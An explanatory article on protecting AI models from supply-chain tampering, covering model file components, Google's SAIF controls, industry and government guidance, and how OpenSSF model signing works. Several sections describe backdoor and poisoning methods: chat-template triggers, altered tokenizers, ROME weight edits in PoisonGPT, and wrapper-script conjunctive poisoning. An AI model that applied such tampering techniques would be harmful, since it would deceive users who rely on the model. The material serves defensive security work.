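# Protecting AI models and training code from tampering: signing, controlled registries and checks on downloaded models

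## What a model is made of and where it can be altered

A developer trains an AI model and saves it as a set of files, which other people then store, copy, convert and republish before a program loads them. Anyone who can change the files along the way can change how the model behaves, and can sometimes run their own software on the machine that loads it.

A supply chain is the path from a product's raw materials to its user, and attacks on software supply chains predate the current AI industry. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, intruders hid malicious code in updates to a network program, which gave them a way into thousands of companies and the US government. In *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) cite this attack and argue that the defences built for ordinary software also suit AI models. Their white paper is part of a series on Google's Secure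 AI Framework (SAIF), a published set of AI security risks and controls. In security engineering, an artifact is any file or set of files used or produced in making a model, whether a dataset, a code library or the finished model.

### The files

People often use "the model" to mean the weights, the numbers learned in training. Weights make up most of the files by size, but to run the model, a program also needs a description of how the weights fit together and a way to convert text into numbers and back.

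| Part | What it does | What it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | Hidden behaviour; also code, if the file format allows it |
| Configuration | Describes the model's structure and settings | Usually settings only; some formats let it embed code |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into numbers for the model, and the model's output back into text | No code, but control over what goes in and comes out |
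| Chat template | Turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads | A small program that can add instructions at every use |
| Loading code | Builds models whose design the standard libraries do not cover | Any code, with the rights of the user who runs it |

The format of a weights file matters as much as the numbers in it. A file in pickle, a Python format long commonly used for weights, can run code as soon as a program opens it. Safetensors, a newer format, holds only numbers and a header.

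A configuration is mostly a list of settings, but a file that describes a whole model can also contain code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examines five widely used machine-learning frameworks. One of them, Keras, describes a model in JSON, a text format for data, but the description may include a type of layer that wraps arbitrary Python code. Keras offers a "safe mode" that blocks such layers. The paper reports six previously unknown flaws that each let a prepared model file run code, including ways around safe mode.

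A language model's tokenizer holds the table that pairs each fragment of text, called a token, with the number the model uses for it. The tokenizer contains no program, but all text passes through it. Turning numbers back into text is the last step before the output reaches a user or another program, as Divyanshu explains in *Tokenizer Tampering* (2026). In an example from the chipmaker NVIDIA, a model correctly chooses the number for "deny", but an altered tokenizer prints "allow". The table is plain text and much easier to edit than weights. According to ControlPlane's *Tampered Tokenizers*, changes to the table also survive fine-tuning (further training for a narrower task), so models built on the affected one inherit them.

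Chat templates run every time someone uses the model. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered the templates of eighteen models, without changing the weights, so that a chosen phrase in the user's message activated hidden instructions. Average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase appeared, and they measured no loss when it didn't.

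Custom loading code is rarer. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 (1.74%) of the 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face, the best-known public hub for models. These include prominent models such as DeepSeek-R1. The code runs only if the user turns on a setting, and it then has all of that user's permissions.

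Some models also come with an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts the model for a particular task. A malicious adapter changes the model's behaviour without altering the base weights, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes.

### From training data to a running program

Suppose a laboratory called Alder trains a language model, a volunteer makes a smaller copy of it, and a hospital downloads that copy. Four kinds of attacker could alter the model before the hospital uses it. An insider abuses legitimate access to Alder's systems. An intruder breaks into those systems. An impostor publishes files under a name that resembles Alder's, without accessing Alder's systems. A compromised distributor is a hub, mirror site or converter that passes on something other than what it received, knowingly or not.

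Alder starts with training code and data. An insider with write access to either can tamper with it, and outsiders can reach the data too. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) warns that attackers can put poisoned text on web pages that developers later collect, and that a compromised Python package could silently modify training data. Tampering this early is very useful to an attacker because Alder itself then releases the affected model and vouches for it.

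Intruders can also tamper with a model during training. Large runs are long and expensive, so many training libraries let engineers add new data or code to a run in progress. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that this leaves more ways in than an ordinary software build has. Someone who controls the training machines can give the model a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears. If Alder builds on another developer's model, its own model inherits whatever others did to the original.

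Different teams, and sometimes different companies, train a base model, fine-tune it and build it into an application, as Google described when it released a library for signing models in April 2025. Between these stages, they hand the model over through a hub or shared storage. An insider who can write to that storage can change the weights without touching the training process, and the change then reaches every application built on them.

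Alder next publishes the model on a public hub. An intruder who steals an employee's login can replace the files in Alder's own repository, which users have most reason to trust. An impostor can copy the model, alter it and offer it elsewhere as an improved version. MITRE catalogues this tactic under *Publish Poisoned Models*, which also covers new models. A break-in at the hub would expose every model stored there to tampering.

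The hospital's computers cannot run the full model, so the hospital looks for a quantized copy, which stores the weights with fewer bits. Most such copies use GGUF, a single-file format that bundles the weights with the tokenizer and the chat template. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. Developers typically release full-precision weights and leave the conversion to volunteers. The volunteer who converts Alder's model can change any part of it. Conversion itself changes the file, so the hospital has no reason to be suspicious when its copy differs from Alder's release.

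Model files can also be altered during or after download. A mirror or proxy server can swap them in transit, and an attacker with access to the hospital's folder of downloaded models can swap them there. Siddiq and colleagues note that the altered copy then loads repeatedly without further contact with the hub. An intruder already on the machine can also change files just before they are loaded. NVIDIA describes a script that rewrites the tokenizer whenever a new session starts.

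When the hospital loads a model, an altered tokenizer or template lets the attacker control the model's answers, while altered code lets the attacker control the hospital's machine, including any files and passwords the user can access. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that in 2023 and early 2024 people downloaded several seemingly ordinary models that could steal data or give attackers access.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance

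Alder can help the hospital detect some of these changes. A standard program can reduce the file that holds the weights to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. Suppose the hash of Alder's file begins 7c1e, and someone alters a single weight, producing a file whose hash begins b940. A hospital that knows the correct hash can see that the file has been altered and so has lost its integrity.

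The hash does not help if the attacker controls the page where Alder published it, since the attacker can replace 7c1e with b940 there too. Alder therefore adds a digital signature, a value it computes from the hash using a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and nobody without the private key can produce a valid one for b940. A valid signature establishes authenticity, meaning that the files come from the stated party. In practice Alder would sign a manifest, a list of all the model's files with the hash of each, because if it signed only the weights, an attacker could change the tokenizer or the template without invalidating the signature.

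Neither check covers what happened before Alder signed. If an intruder poisoned the training data, the hospital receives exactly the files that Alder released, with a valid signature, but the model is still bad. To help trace such problems, Alder can record the files' provenance, which is their history, including the code, data and earlier models that went into them and the process that produced them. It can record this in an attestation, a signed statement about an artifact. The attestation will not reveal the poisoning by itself, but once someone discovers that a dataset was bad, Alder can look up every model it trained on that dataset.

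### Why altered weights are hard to notice

Programmers keep source code in version control, which records each change, so a colleague can read the changed lines and ask what they do. Even a finished program can be reverse engineered with enough effort. Chaudhuri and colleagues contrast this with a model's weights, which are too numerous for anyone to predict the model's behavior by reading them. Testing the model covers only a small fraction of the possible inputs.

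A user with a trusted copy of the original model can easily find which numbers changed in another version, but may still not know whether the changes matter. Fine-tuning and quantization change many of the numbers for legitimate reasons, and a harmful change looks the same as a legitimate one.

Ordinary software can sometimes be checked by rebuilding it from source and comparing the results. This is rarely possible with a trained model. Chuvakin (2025) observes in *Same same but also different* that training often consists of ad hoc steps that are not recorded in any central configuration, and that version control is less mature for datasets than for code.

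### PoisonGPT

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe a 2023 demonstration of tampering by the company Mithril Security. They edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, using ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). This method locates the part of the network that matters most for a given fact and makes a small change to the weights there. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the edited model answered Yuri Gagarin. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

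The edited model and the original differed by 0.1% in accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark, and Huynh and Hardouin concluded that evaluation can hardly detect such edits. But ToxiGen deals with hateful language, so nobody would expect it to detect a change to one fact about the moon. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence. They changed 1.1% of a model's weights to plant false medical facts, tested 1,025 of them, and found that the model also repeated the falsehoods when questions were reworded. Its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts ordinary text, did not change.

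PoisonGPT itself did little harm. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), it had just over 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled it, and Huynh believed that most of those users knew what it was. Its page warned that it was not the real EleutherAI, but did not say that the model would give false information. Mithril was selling a tool to certify where models come from. Hugging Face's head of communications called the framing an advertisement, but agreed that current methods of examining models can miss critical behaviour.

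Researchers have since become better at finding such edits. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a tracer on 600 known edits. It identified the planted answer from the altered weights alone in about 98% of ROME edits to GPT-J. A separate technique restored the original answer in up to 80% of them, compared with about 63% on Qwen2.5, a newer model. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) concluded that these edits suppress the old fact rather than overwrite it, which may be why it can be recovered.

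But attackers can choose other methods. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that detectors need training for each editing method and do poorly on unfamiliar ones. Newer methods also do less damage to the rest of the model, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), so testers have fewer symptoms to find.

In October 2023, Google proposed that developers sign their models, so that an altered copy either fails the signature check or can be traced to whoever signed it. Because an impostor can also sign files, this protects someone downloading an EleutherAI model only if they check that the signature is EleutherAI's.

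A careful user of GPT-J-6B would have needed to know whether the files were the ones EleutherAI released, whether EleutherAI had produced them as it claimed, and whether they were safe to use. The PoisonGPT files were not the ones EleutherAI released, and a signature check could have revealed this. A trustworthy provenance record would link the genuine weights to a training run, and the edited weights would not match it. Neither check would show whether the genuine model was safe, because EleutherAI could sign its files, document the training in full and still release a model that had learned falsehoods from its data.

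## What Google's Secure AI Framework asks for

SAIF is a voluntary guide to securing AI systems, which Google launched in June 2023. In its announcement, Google called it a conceptual framework and based it on practices it already used for ordinary software, such as reviewing code and controlling the supply chain. It has six elements:

- Extend existing security foundations to AI.
- Include AI in the detection of threats and the response to them.
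- Automate defences.
- Apply the same controls across all of an organisation's platforms.
- Adjust controls through constant testing and feedback.
- Assess AI risks in the context of the business that uses the system.

Phil Venables, then head of security at Google Cloud, argued in Axios' *Google lays out its vision for securing AI* (2023) that basic measures like these can manage many of AI's risks. Tampering falls mainly under the first element, but the early advice on it was thin. Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach*, a guide to putting the elements into practice, covers the supply chain in one short paragraph. Organisations should identify, categorise and secure their code, training data and other assets, and watch for unauthorised access. The guide doesn't mention hashes or signatures.

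Google later added the *SAIF Map*, which lists 15 risks and controls for each. It divides the work between "model creators", who train or fine-tune models, and "model consumers", who build products with them. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model is therefore a creator too.

Google sets no tests for SAIF and issues no certificates, so an organisation cannot pass or fail it. The closest thing is Google's *Risk Self Assessment*, an online questionnaire that sorts the risks into those an organisation still faces and those it has mitigated. The result depends entirely on the user's own answers, which Google does not collect, and Google warns that it is no substitute for professional advice. Hansen (2025) stated in written testimony to the US Congress that SAIF governs how Google builds controls into its own AI systems, but this too is the company's own account. Other organisations can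 draw on SAIF when setting stricter requirements. HITRUST, which runs a security certification scheme, lists the 2023 guide among the sources that discuss one of its requirements for AI systems.

### Four controls against tampering

SAIF calls the main risk Model Source Tampering. Google's *Risks* defines it as tampering with a model's source code, weights or dependencies (other software that the code needs), through a supply-chain attack or by an insider. The example is an attack on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, in which an attacker got a malicious package installed with the nightly test version. The attacker used dependency confusion, which means publishing a package under the same name as one the software already relies on, so that the installer fetches the wrong one. Google also includes backdoors in the design of the network, which can survive a complete retraining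 of the weights.

The definition does not mention tokenizers or chat templates. A reader can take "model" to include them, but someone who follows the list literally could protect the weights and leave the template unprotected.

Google assigns four controls to this risk. The wording below follows Google's *Controls*.

| Control | What Google asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Secure-by-default tooling | Frameworks, libraries, systems and hardware that protect AI assets without special configuration | Which tools, settings or file formats qualify |
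| Integrity management | Verifiable protection of all data, models and code used to produce models, during development and deployment | Whether to use hashes or signatures, who checks them, and what happens when a check fails |
| Access controls | As little internal access as possible to models, weights and datasets, in storage and in use | How many people may have access, and whether one person may change a model alone |
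| Inventory | A tracked list of all data, code, models and transformation tools used in AI applications | What to record about each item |

Integrity management is the control closest to signing, and its key word is "verifiably". If the laboratory Alder merely trusts its storage system to keep files unchanged, it has not met the control, because nobody can check. Alder could meet it with a list of hashes in a spreadsheet, but an insider able to edit both the weights and the spreadsheet would easily defeat that. A signed manifest would also meet the control and give much better protection.

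Access controls reduce the number of people who could do this. But the wording does not distinguish read access from write access, and the matching self-assessment question covers only unauthorised "reading or copying", which fits theft. A laboratory could answer yes because it encrypts its weights and logs every download, even if dozens of engineers can still overwrite the weights.

An inventory helps Alder find every copy of a model after someone discovers a problem, though it prevents nothing by itself. Usefully, it also covers "transformation tools", such as the programs that convert or quantize a model. Secure-by-default tooling is the vaguest of the four controls. It could reasonably mean choosing safetensors over pickle, but Google does not name any format. It is also the only control that Google assigns to a related risk, Model Deployment Tampering, which covers changes to the systems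 that run a finished model.

*Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, a chapter of a verification standard from the security non-profit OWASP, is much more specific than SAIF's integrity control. It requires authorised parties to sign every model artifact, including weights, configuration, tokenizers, base models, fine-tuned versions and adapters. The organisation must check the signatures when it approves a deployment and again when it loads the model, and block anything unsigned or altered. An auditor can test this by changing one byte of a tokenizer and trying to deploy it. SAIF's control offers no comparable test, because Google doesn't say what should happen to an altered artifact.

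### Whose job it is

Google's pages are inconsistent about who should act against Model Source Tampering. The risks page lists only model creators as able to mitigate it, but the controls page assigns all four controls to creators and also to consumers "if storing models". Google's *SAIF risk map components* supports the controls page, with a note that consumers who store models should consider the same storage risks as creators.

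The controls page more sensibly gives the job of protecting a model to whoever stores it, so the hospital that downloads a copy of Alder's model must protect that copy. If the hospital looked up the risk by name instead, it would conclude that the problem belonged to Alder, which cannot protect a file in the hospital's folder or one that a volunteer has converted. A company that only sends questions to a model on someone else's servers has no files to check and must rely on the provider.

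### What Google added later

The 2024 white paper by Chaudhuri and colleagues adds the most useful detail to the original text. It lists the fields Google records internally for every model and dataset, including a unique version identifier, the owner, the format, the location and a SHA-256 hash (a widely used modern type). The inventory control leaves out this detail. Chaudhuri and colleagues also recommend signing the artifact itself and capturing information about it while it is being made, since organisations find that information hard to add afterwards. For models from outside an organisation, they advise treating the publisher as untrusted.

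Google was still adopting signed provenance for its own models in April 2024, so on this point SAIF did not describe finished practice at the company in 2023. It was using SLSA, a graded standard for build records that grew out of Google's internal checks. Chaudhuri and colleagues listed questions they wanted the industry to settle, including whether developers should sign datasets and whether public hubs should verify provenance.

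*Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, December 2025) matches each control to Google's cloud services. For access, it recommends giving each account only the permissions it needs and placing a security perimeter around sensitive projects. For inventory, it suggests a model registry and a service that keeps up to 35 days of history on a customer's cloud assets. That history is too short for investigating a model altered two months ago, which would require other records.

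Their suggestions on integrity vary in strength:

- **Storage checks.** Customers can supply an MD5 or CRC32C value when they upload a file, and the storage service compares it with what arrives. This catches damaged transfers. It is weak against an attacker, who can easily alter a file without changing its CRC32C value and can prepare two different files with the same MD5 hash.
- **Older versions.** The storage service can keep the previous version of a file when someone replaces it. Administrators can then restore a good copy, provided they notice the change.
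- **Deployment checks.** A service called Binary Authorization can refuse to run a container image, a packaged program with everything it needs, unless a trusted party has signed it. If a team keeps its weights outside the image, as teams often do with large models, the signature on the image does not cover them.

On signing models specifically, Curry and Beanish refer readers to a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. Adkins and Venables (2024) announced the group in July 2024 in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI*, with SAIF as one of its starting points. In September 2025, Google donated SAIF's data to the group, including the risk map, which the Coalition for Secure AI (2025) promised to keep updating.

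The Coalition for Secure AI has since made the map much more specific. Its version of the integrity control lists cryptographic signatures, attestations, rules about which repositories to trust, and offline file verification. Six controls now apply to Model Source Tampering instead of four, with hardware isolation and execution integrity added. Under execution integrity, operators should check signatures or hashes when the model runs and keep a permanent record of changes to the running system. This addresses a gap in the original map, because an intruder can alter a file after the hospital has checked its download. The coalition also lists separate risks for malicious adapters and for files that run code when opened.

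It replaced Google's two roles with seven, including model provider, data provider and the party that serves the model. This mostly settles the confusion about responsibility, because an organisation that runs a downloaded model now has integrity and access duties under its own heading. Oddly, the inventory control now names only model and data providers, although the hospital has as much need as Alder to know which models it holds.

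The coalition's November 2025 paper, *Signing ML Artifacts*, sets out three stages, which OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) summarises. An organisation first signs its models so that others can detect changes. It then links signatures to show how one model derives from another. Finally, it adds structured attestations and automatic rules about what it will accept.

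### Official guidance and law

Google's *Why SAIF?* says the framework can help organisations meet "forthcoming standards" from the US standards agency NIST, namely its AI Risk Management Framework and its Secure Software Development Framework. NIST had already published both when SAIF appeared. The AI Risk Management Framework is even more general than SAIF. The Coalition for Secure AI noted, when matching its own controls to NIST's categories, that the categories were too broad for specific technical measures. It paired its integrity control with an item on measuring whether a system performs well in realistic conditions, which has little to do with altered files.

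NIST's 2024 supplement to the software framework, Special Publication 800-218A, is a better comparison because it directly covers generative AI. NIST recommends that developers provide hashes or signatures for a model and its components and track the model's provenance. It also recommends that anyone acquiring a model verify its integrity and provenance and scan it for malicious content before use. These recommendations fit within SAIF's controls, but NIST names the methods and explicitly addresses those who acquire models.

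In April 2024, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, joint guidance for organisations that run AI systems other people developed. It recommends using signatures and checksums to confirm where each artifact came from and that it is intact. It also recommends that staff inspect an imported model in a separate, secure area before running it in the organisation's main environment, using scanners for malicious code where these exist. SAIF's four controls don't include this inspection. The guidance is the most practical of the official texts for the hospital.

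These American and Five Eyes documents are guidance, which companies can ignore unless a contract or another rule makes it compulsory, but the European Union's AI Act is binding. Providers of high-risk AI systems must make them resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data and pre-trained components. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

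However, the Act does not require signatures, so a provider could comply without signing any files if its other measures were good enough. The legal duty also falls mainly on the provider. A hospital that only uses a finished product therefore has less to do, but one that builds its own high-risk system around Alder's model may become a provider itself. Under all of these texts, developers should protect models and data from unauthorised change. NIST and the Five Eyes agencies are stricter than SAIF about how to do this, and the EU is stricter about consequences.

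### Whether SAIF favours Google's products

Google sells many of the services that an organisation might use to follow its advice. The 2023 announcement gave Google's own AI platform as an example of good practice. Google Cloud describes the controls as "technology-agnostic", but the options for protecting models and data in the December 2025 paper are overwhelmingly Google services. Google Cloud also puts a link to its Mandiant security consultants beside the self-assessment questions, so a customer who starts there and follows the links can easily end up choosing only Google services.

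The reply is strongest on signing. Google gave SLSA to the Open Source Security Foundation, and its model-signing library uses Sigstore, a free public service. The related OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification is also open, and other companies use it. NVIDIA, for example, signs models in its catalogue to this standard, and users can verify them with a free Python tool. The coalition that now maintains the risk map has more than 40 industry partners, including Google's competitors Microsoft and IBM, so it is less dependent on Google. It is still not independent of vendors, because several of its main sponsors sell security products.

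The hospital could therefore check Alder's signature without buying anything from Google. The other three controls are harder to separate from a supplier, because access rules, inventories and secure defaults depend on the systems an organisation already runs. If the hospital uses another cloud or its own servers, its staff will have to find equivalents for most of what Curry and Beanish recommend.

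## How a model is signed and checked

With OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a publisher signs all of a model's files together and puts the signature in one small extra file, without changing the model. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues presented the format in June 2025 in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. It is meant for models of any size and file type, so a publisher can sign a pickle file as easily as a safetensors file, but the signature does not make the pickle file any safer to open.

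### Signing

Suppose Alder releases a small model made up of three files: the weights, a tokenizer and a configuration. An engineer runs a signing program on the folder. As the source code in Sigstore's *model_signing.signing* shows, the standard program hashes the files, builds a manifest, signs it and writes the result to disk. In more detail:

1. The program computes a hash of each file, using SHA-256 or BLAKE2, another modern hash function.
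2. It builds the manifest, which pairs each file's path with its hash.
3. It puts the manifest into a canonical form, meaning one fixed order and layout. A signature covers exact bytes, so the same entries in a different order would not match it. From the ordered hashes, the program also computes a root hash, a single value that identifies the whole model.
4. It writes the manifest as a statement in the format of in-toto, an open framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject (the artifact and its hash), a predicate (the claim about it) and a label for the type of claim. In OMS the subject is the root hash and the predicate contains the list of files.
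5. It signs the statement and puts statement and signature together in a DSSE envelope (Dead Simple Signing Envelope). Without the envelope, Alder would need one file for the manifest and another for the signature.
6. It wraps the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, which adds what a user needs to check the signature, such as a public key or certificates. It saves the bundle beside the model, by default as model.sig.

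The manifest for Alder's model has three entries, with the hashes shortened here to four characters:

| Path | Hash |
|---|---|
| config.json | e08d |
| model.safetensors | 7c1e |
| tokenizer.json | 52af |

The layout stays the same whichever kind of key Alder uses. The Coalition for Secure AI considered other formats for the manifest, including SPDX, an international standard for listing the components of software, but found that they do more than a model signature needs.

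Some files are left out of the manifest. The signature file cannot list its own hash, because writing the hash into the file would change it. The program also skips the records kept by Git, the version-control system many hubs use, as Red Hat's *rh model signing* explains. ralphbean (2025), a contributor to the project, submitted a change that leaves out other signature and attestation files by default, because adding a new attestation to the folder would otherwise invalidate the original signature.

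Alder should sign a model as soon as training ends. If Alder waits until publication, an insider can alter the weights first, and Alder will then sign the altered version. The coalition considers a second attestation at publication worthwhile because it shows that the files went through Alder's normal release process. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes building signing into machine-learning libraries, so that the command that saves a model also signs it. This would suit researchers, who save models often and rarely think about signatures.

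### Checking

The hospital downloads the model and the bundle, and must decide whose signature to accept. Sigstore's *model_signing* rightly offers no default, since a valid signature from a stranger proves very little. Establishing which key or identity belongs to Alder is harder than checking the signature.

The program first checks the signature on the statement, since an attacker could have replaced the hashes inside. If the signature is valid, the program extracts the expected hashes, hashes the files on disk in the same way and checks that every entry in the two lists matches. It can usually choose the right hashing settings automatically because the statement records how Alder hashed the files. *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool* describes a procedure that ends with a comparison of the root hash.

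Checking a signed model takes a few commands. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* uses a Llama 3.1 model as its example. The customer downloads the model, its signature file and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs the check on the model folder.

A hub can run the same check when someone uploads a model and display the result on the model's page. Sigstore users can rely on the hub's check or run their own. The hospital should run its own, because an attacker who controls the hub can also change the result on the page.

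### A changed byte and an added file

Suppose an attacker changes one byte of tokenizer.json on the hospital's disk, so that its hash becomes 9b36. The signature on the statement is still valid because the statement hasn't changed, but the hash comparison fails because the signed list has 52af for that file. The attacker could change the list to 9b36, but then the signature would be invalid.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) shows a similar failure with one of IBM's Granite models. The demonstrator signed the model, deleted its config.json, ran the check again and got the error "Signature mismatch". The wording is slightly misleading, because the folder had changed and the signature had not.

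Suppose the hospital restores the tokenizer and the attacker adds a fourth file, chat_template.jinja. The three original files match their hashes, but the check still fails because the new file is not on the signed list. Without this rule, an attacker could change how the model behaves without altering any signed file, if the hospital's loading program picks up any template with the expected name. IBM's *signature verification* instructions tell users to make sure that they have not added, removed or modified anything before they run the check.

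Users can relax the rule. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the program has gained one option to ignore chosen paths and another to ignore every file that the manifest does not list. These options change the result as follows:

| What the attacker does | Normal check | Ignoring chat_template.jinja | Ignoring all unlisted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes one byte of tokenizer.json | Fails | Fails | Fails |
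| Adds chat_template.jinja | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Adds custom_code.py | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Ignoring some paths is reasonable. IBM's own command ignores .git and .gitattributes, which Git creates and the model does not use when it runs. The option to ignore all unlisted files is much riskier, because the user cannot know in advance which files it will let through. If the hospital needs that option, staff can copy only the listed files into a clean folder and load the model from there.

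Alder can also exclude paths from the signature. If it leaves out README.md so that staff can correct the documentation later, anyone else can rewrite that file without causing verification to fail. This is reasonable for a README but would be a serious mistake for a template. A false README could still persuade a user to run a harmful command.

### Why one signature covers the whole set

Alder could instead sign each file separately. But if it later released version 2 of the model with a corrected tokenizer, an attacker could combine the new weights with the old tokenizer. Each file would have a genuine signature from Alder and pass its check, although Alder never released that combination. Red Hat points out that users can mix signed files by accident too. Separate signatures also do not reveal a missing file.

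A shared manifest solves both problems. An attacker can still offer the whole of version 1 with its valid signature, so the hospital must also check that it has the version it wanted. The coalition therefore overstates the protection when it writes that signing "completely" eliminates the risk from a malicious distributor. A distributor can still pass on an outdated model, or remove the signature if the recipient doesn't require one.

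At the other extreme, Alder could pack everything into one archive and sign a single hash of it. Red Hat objects that Alder would then have to process the entire archive again after a small edit to the configuration, and that users would have to download all of it to check any part. Red Hat also says that checking would require loading the whole archive into memory, which isn't true in general because a program can hash a file piece by piece. With a manifest, Alder only has to rehash the file it changed and sign the new list. The coalition also notes that hubs often offer the same model in several formats, and a manifest lets users check only the files they need.

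OMS keeps the signature in a separate file, called a detached signature. The coalition rejected storing it inside the model because every model format would then need its own way of storing a signature. However, someone who copies a model to another machine can easily leave the signature behind.

### Signing only the weights

Some organisations sign a model's weights but not the small text files around them. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested what an attacker could do with the unsigned files. They did not change the models. They altered a wrapper script, which builds the prompt and formats the answer, and a settings file that the script reads.

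The wrapper contained a hidden marker. At run time, it computed one value from the marker and a secret key and another from its own text, then compared both with values in the settings file. If both matched, the wrapper changed the model's answer, for example by adding a harmless banner. Someone who inspected the settings file alone would have seen only hashes.

In Arif and colleagues' detailed results for five models, the altered output got through in 91% to 100% of cases without any defence, and in 75% to 82% when the weights were signed but the wrapper and settings were not. The attack never touches the weights, and the hidden condition worked every time, so the lower rate is not good evidence that signing the weights gives partial protection. Arif and colleagues attribute results below 100% to the way different tasks display and process output, and to filtering by some defences. Accuracy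 on most tasks hardly changed (from 91.3% to 90.8% on one sentiment test), so an ordinary benchmark would probably miss the attack.

If the publisher also signs the wrapper and settings, a signature check blocks the attack "by construction", according to Arif and colleagues. They did not measure this, but their reasoning is sound because any edit changes a hash. The protection depends on an honest publisher, since a malicious developer can sign a harmful wrapper.

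Wrapper code also often belongs to the application and sits outside the model's folder, so Alder's signature does not cover it. One of the five models was GPT-5.4-mini, which users access over the internet without holding its weights. They still run a wrapper on their own side, and it needs protection. Arif and colleagues propose complementing signing with a small program that compares the wrapper with a trusted hash at run time.

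The attack works only if the secret key is present wherever the wrapper runs, so the attacker needs some control over the victim's setup. Fogel and colleagues' altered chat templates needed no such key and did far more damage to the answers, so they are the stronger argument for signing every file.

### What a signer can claim

An OMS signature supports one kind of claim, that the files are the ones the signer approved. The coalition distinguishes three kinds that a signed statement can make about a model:

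| Kind of claim | General form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Model X has this hash | Alder's release has the root hash 41d7 |
| Provenance | Process P produced model X from inputs I | Alder fine-tuned the model on a named set of medical texts |
| Other property | Model X has property P | The model scored 87% on a medical exam |

Ordinary software already uses the first two. The coalition added the third because people investigating a failure can learn little about a model's behavior from its files and need other evidence.

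Each claim comes from a named party, and the user decides whether to trust that party on that subject. The signature proves only that Alder claimed a score of 87%, not that the model achieved it. If the claim is false, the hospital has firm evidence that Alder made it and can stop trusting Alder. For test results, the hospital would do better to look for a claim from an independent laboratory, which can sign its own statement about the same root hash without Alder's involvement.

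The coalition is less convincing when it claims that signing makes publishers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" if something fails. A signature can help Alder show that someone else altered a model after release, but if the fault was there from the start, the signature shows that Alder released the model with it.

### The maturity levels in practice

The coalition's three maturity levels roughly follow these claims. At level 1, basic artifact integrity, an organisation treats the model as an opaque set of files and binds it to its signer. OMS now offers this level, and NVIDIA has signed every new model in its catalogue this way since March 2025.

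Level 2 adds signature chaining and lineage. Suppose a company called Birch fine-tunes Alder's model for radiology. Birch signs the new files, and its statement refers to the root hash of the original. If Alder later finds a backdoor in its model, the hospital can see that Birch's version descends from it. The chain breaks if any company between Alder and the hospital does not sign its version.

Level 3 adds structured attestations, which describe how each party made and tested the model, and connects them to rules that software can enforce. The hospital might refuse any model with no record of its training data. It can also set rules about things the signature does not cover. The coalition's example is a ban on pickle files.

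*Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, by ralphbean, compares two ways to store these extra statements (attestations), either in a separate bundle for each or in a single file with one bundle per line. Both identify the model by its root hash, so a statement still refers to the right files after someone moves the model from a hub to a company's own storage.

Suppliers will reach these levels at different times, so the coalition wants a system built for level 3 to accept a partner's simpler signatures and still run whatever checks it can. An attacker could exploit this by deleting a model's attestations and leaving only the basic signature, hoping the hospital's software falls back to the weaker check. The hospital can prevent this by setting minimum requirements for each supplier. If Alder normally provides provenance, the software should reject any Alder model that lacks it.

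### How long hashing takes

Signing is fast because the private key is applied only to the short statement. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports a signing time of about 9 milliseconds on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models. Hashing takes far longer because the program must read every byte of the model.

Each step of a hash function such as SHA-256 needs the result of the one before, so only one processor core can work on a file at a time. A manifest lists a separate hash for each file, so several cores can hash different files at once. For very large files, the program can also cut each file into chunks, called shards, and list a hash for each shard. To check these hashes, the user must cut the files in the same places.

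A rough calculation shows what this means for a large model. Assume that:

- the model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, or 140 GB in total;
- Alder has divided it into eight equal files;
- one core hashes 1.4 GB per second;
- the disk delivers 3 GB per second.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that checking 10,000 models of 50 GB each would take 50 to 100 hours. The hashing speed comes from this estimate, which works out at 1.4 GB per second if the check takes 100 hours.

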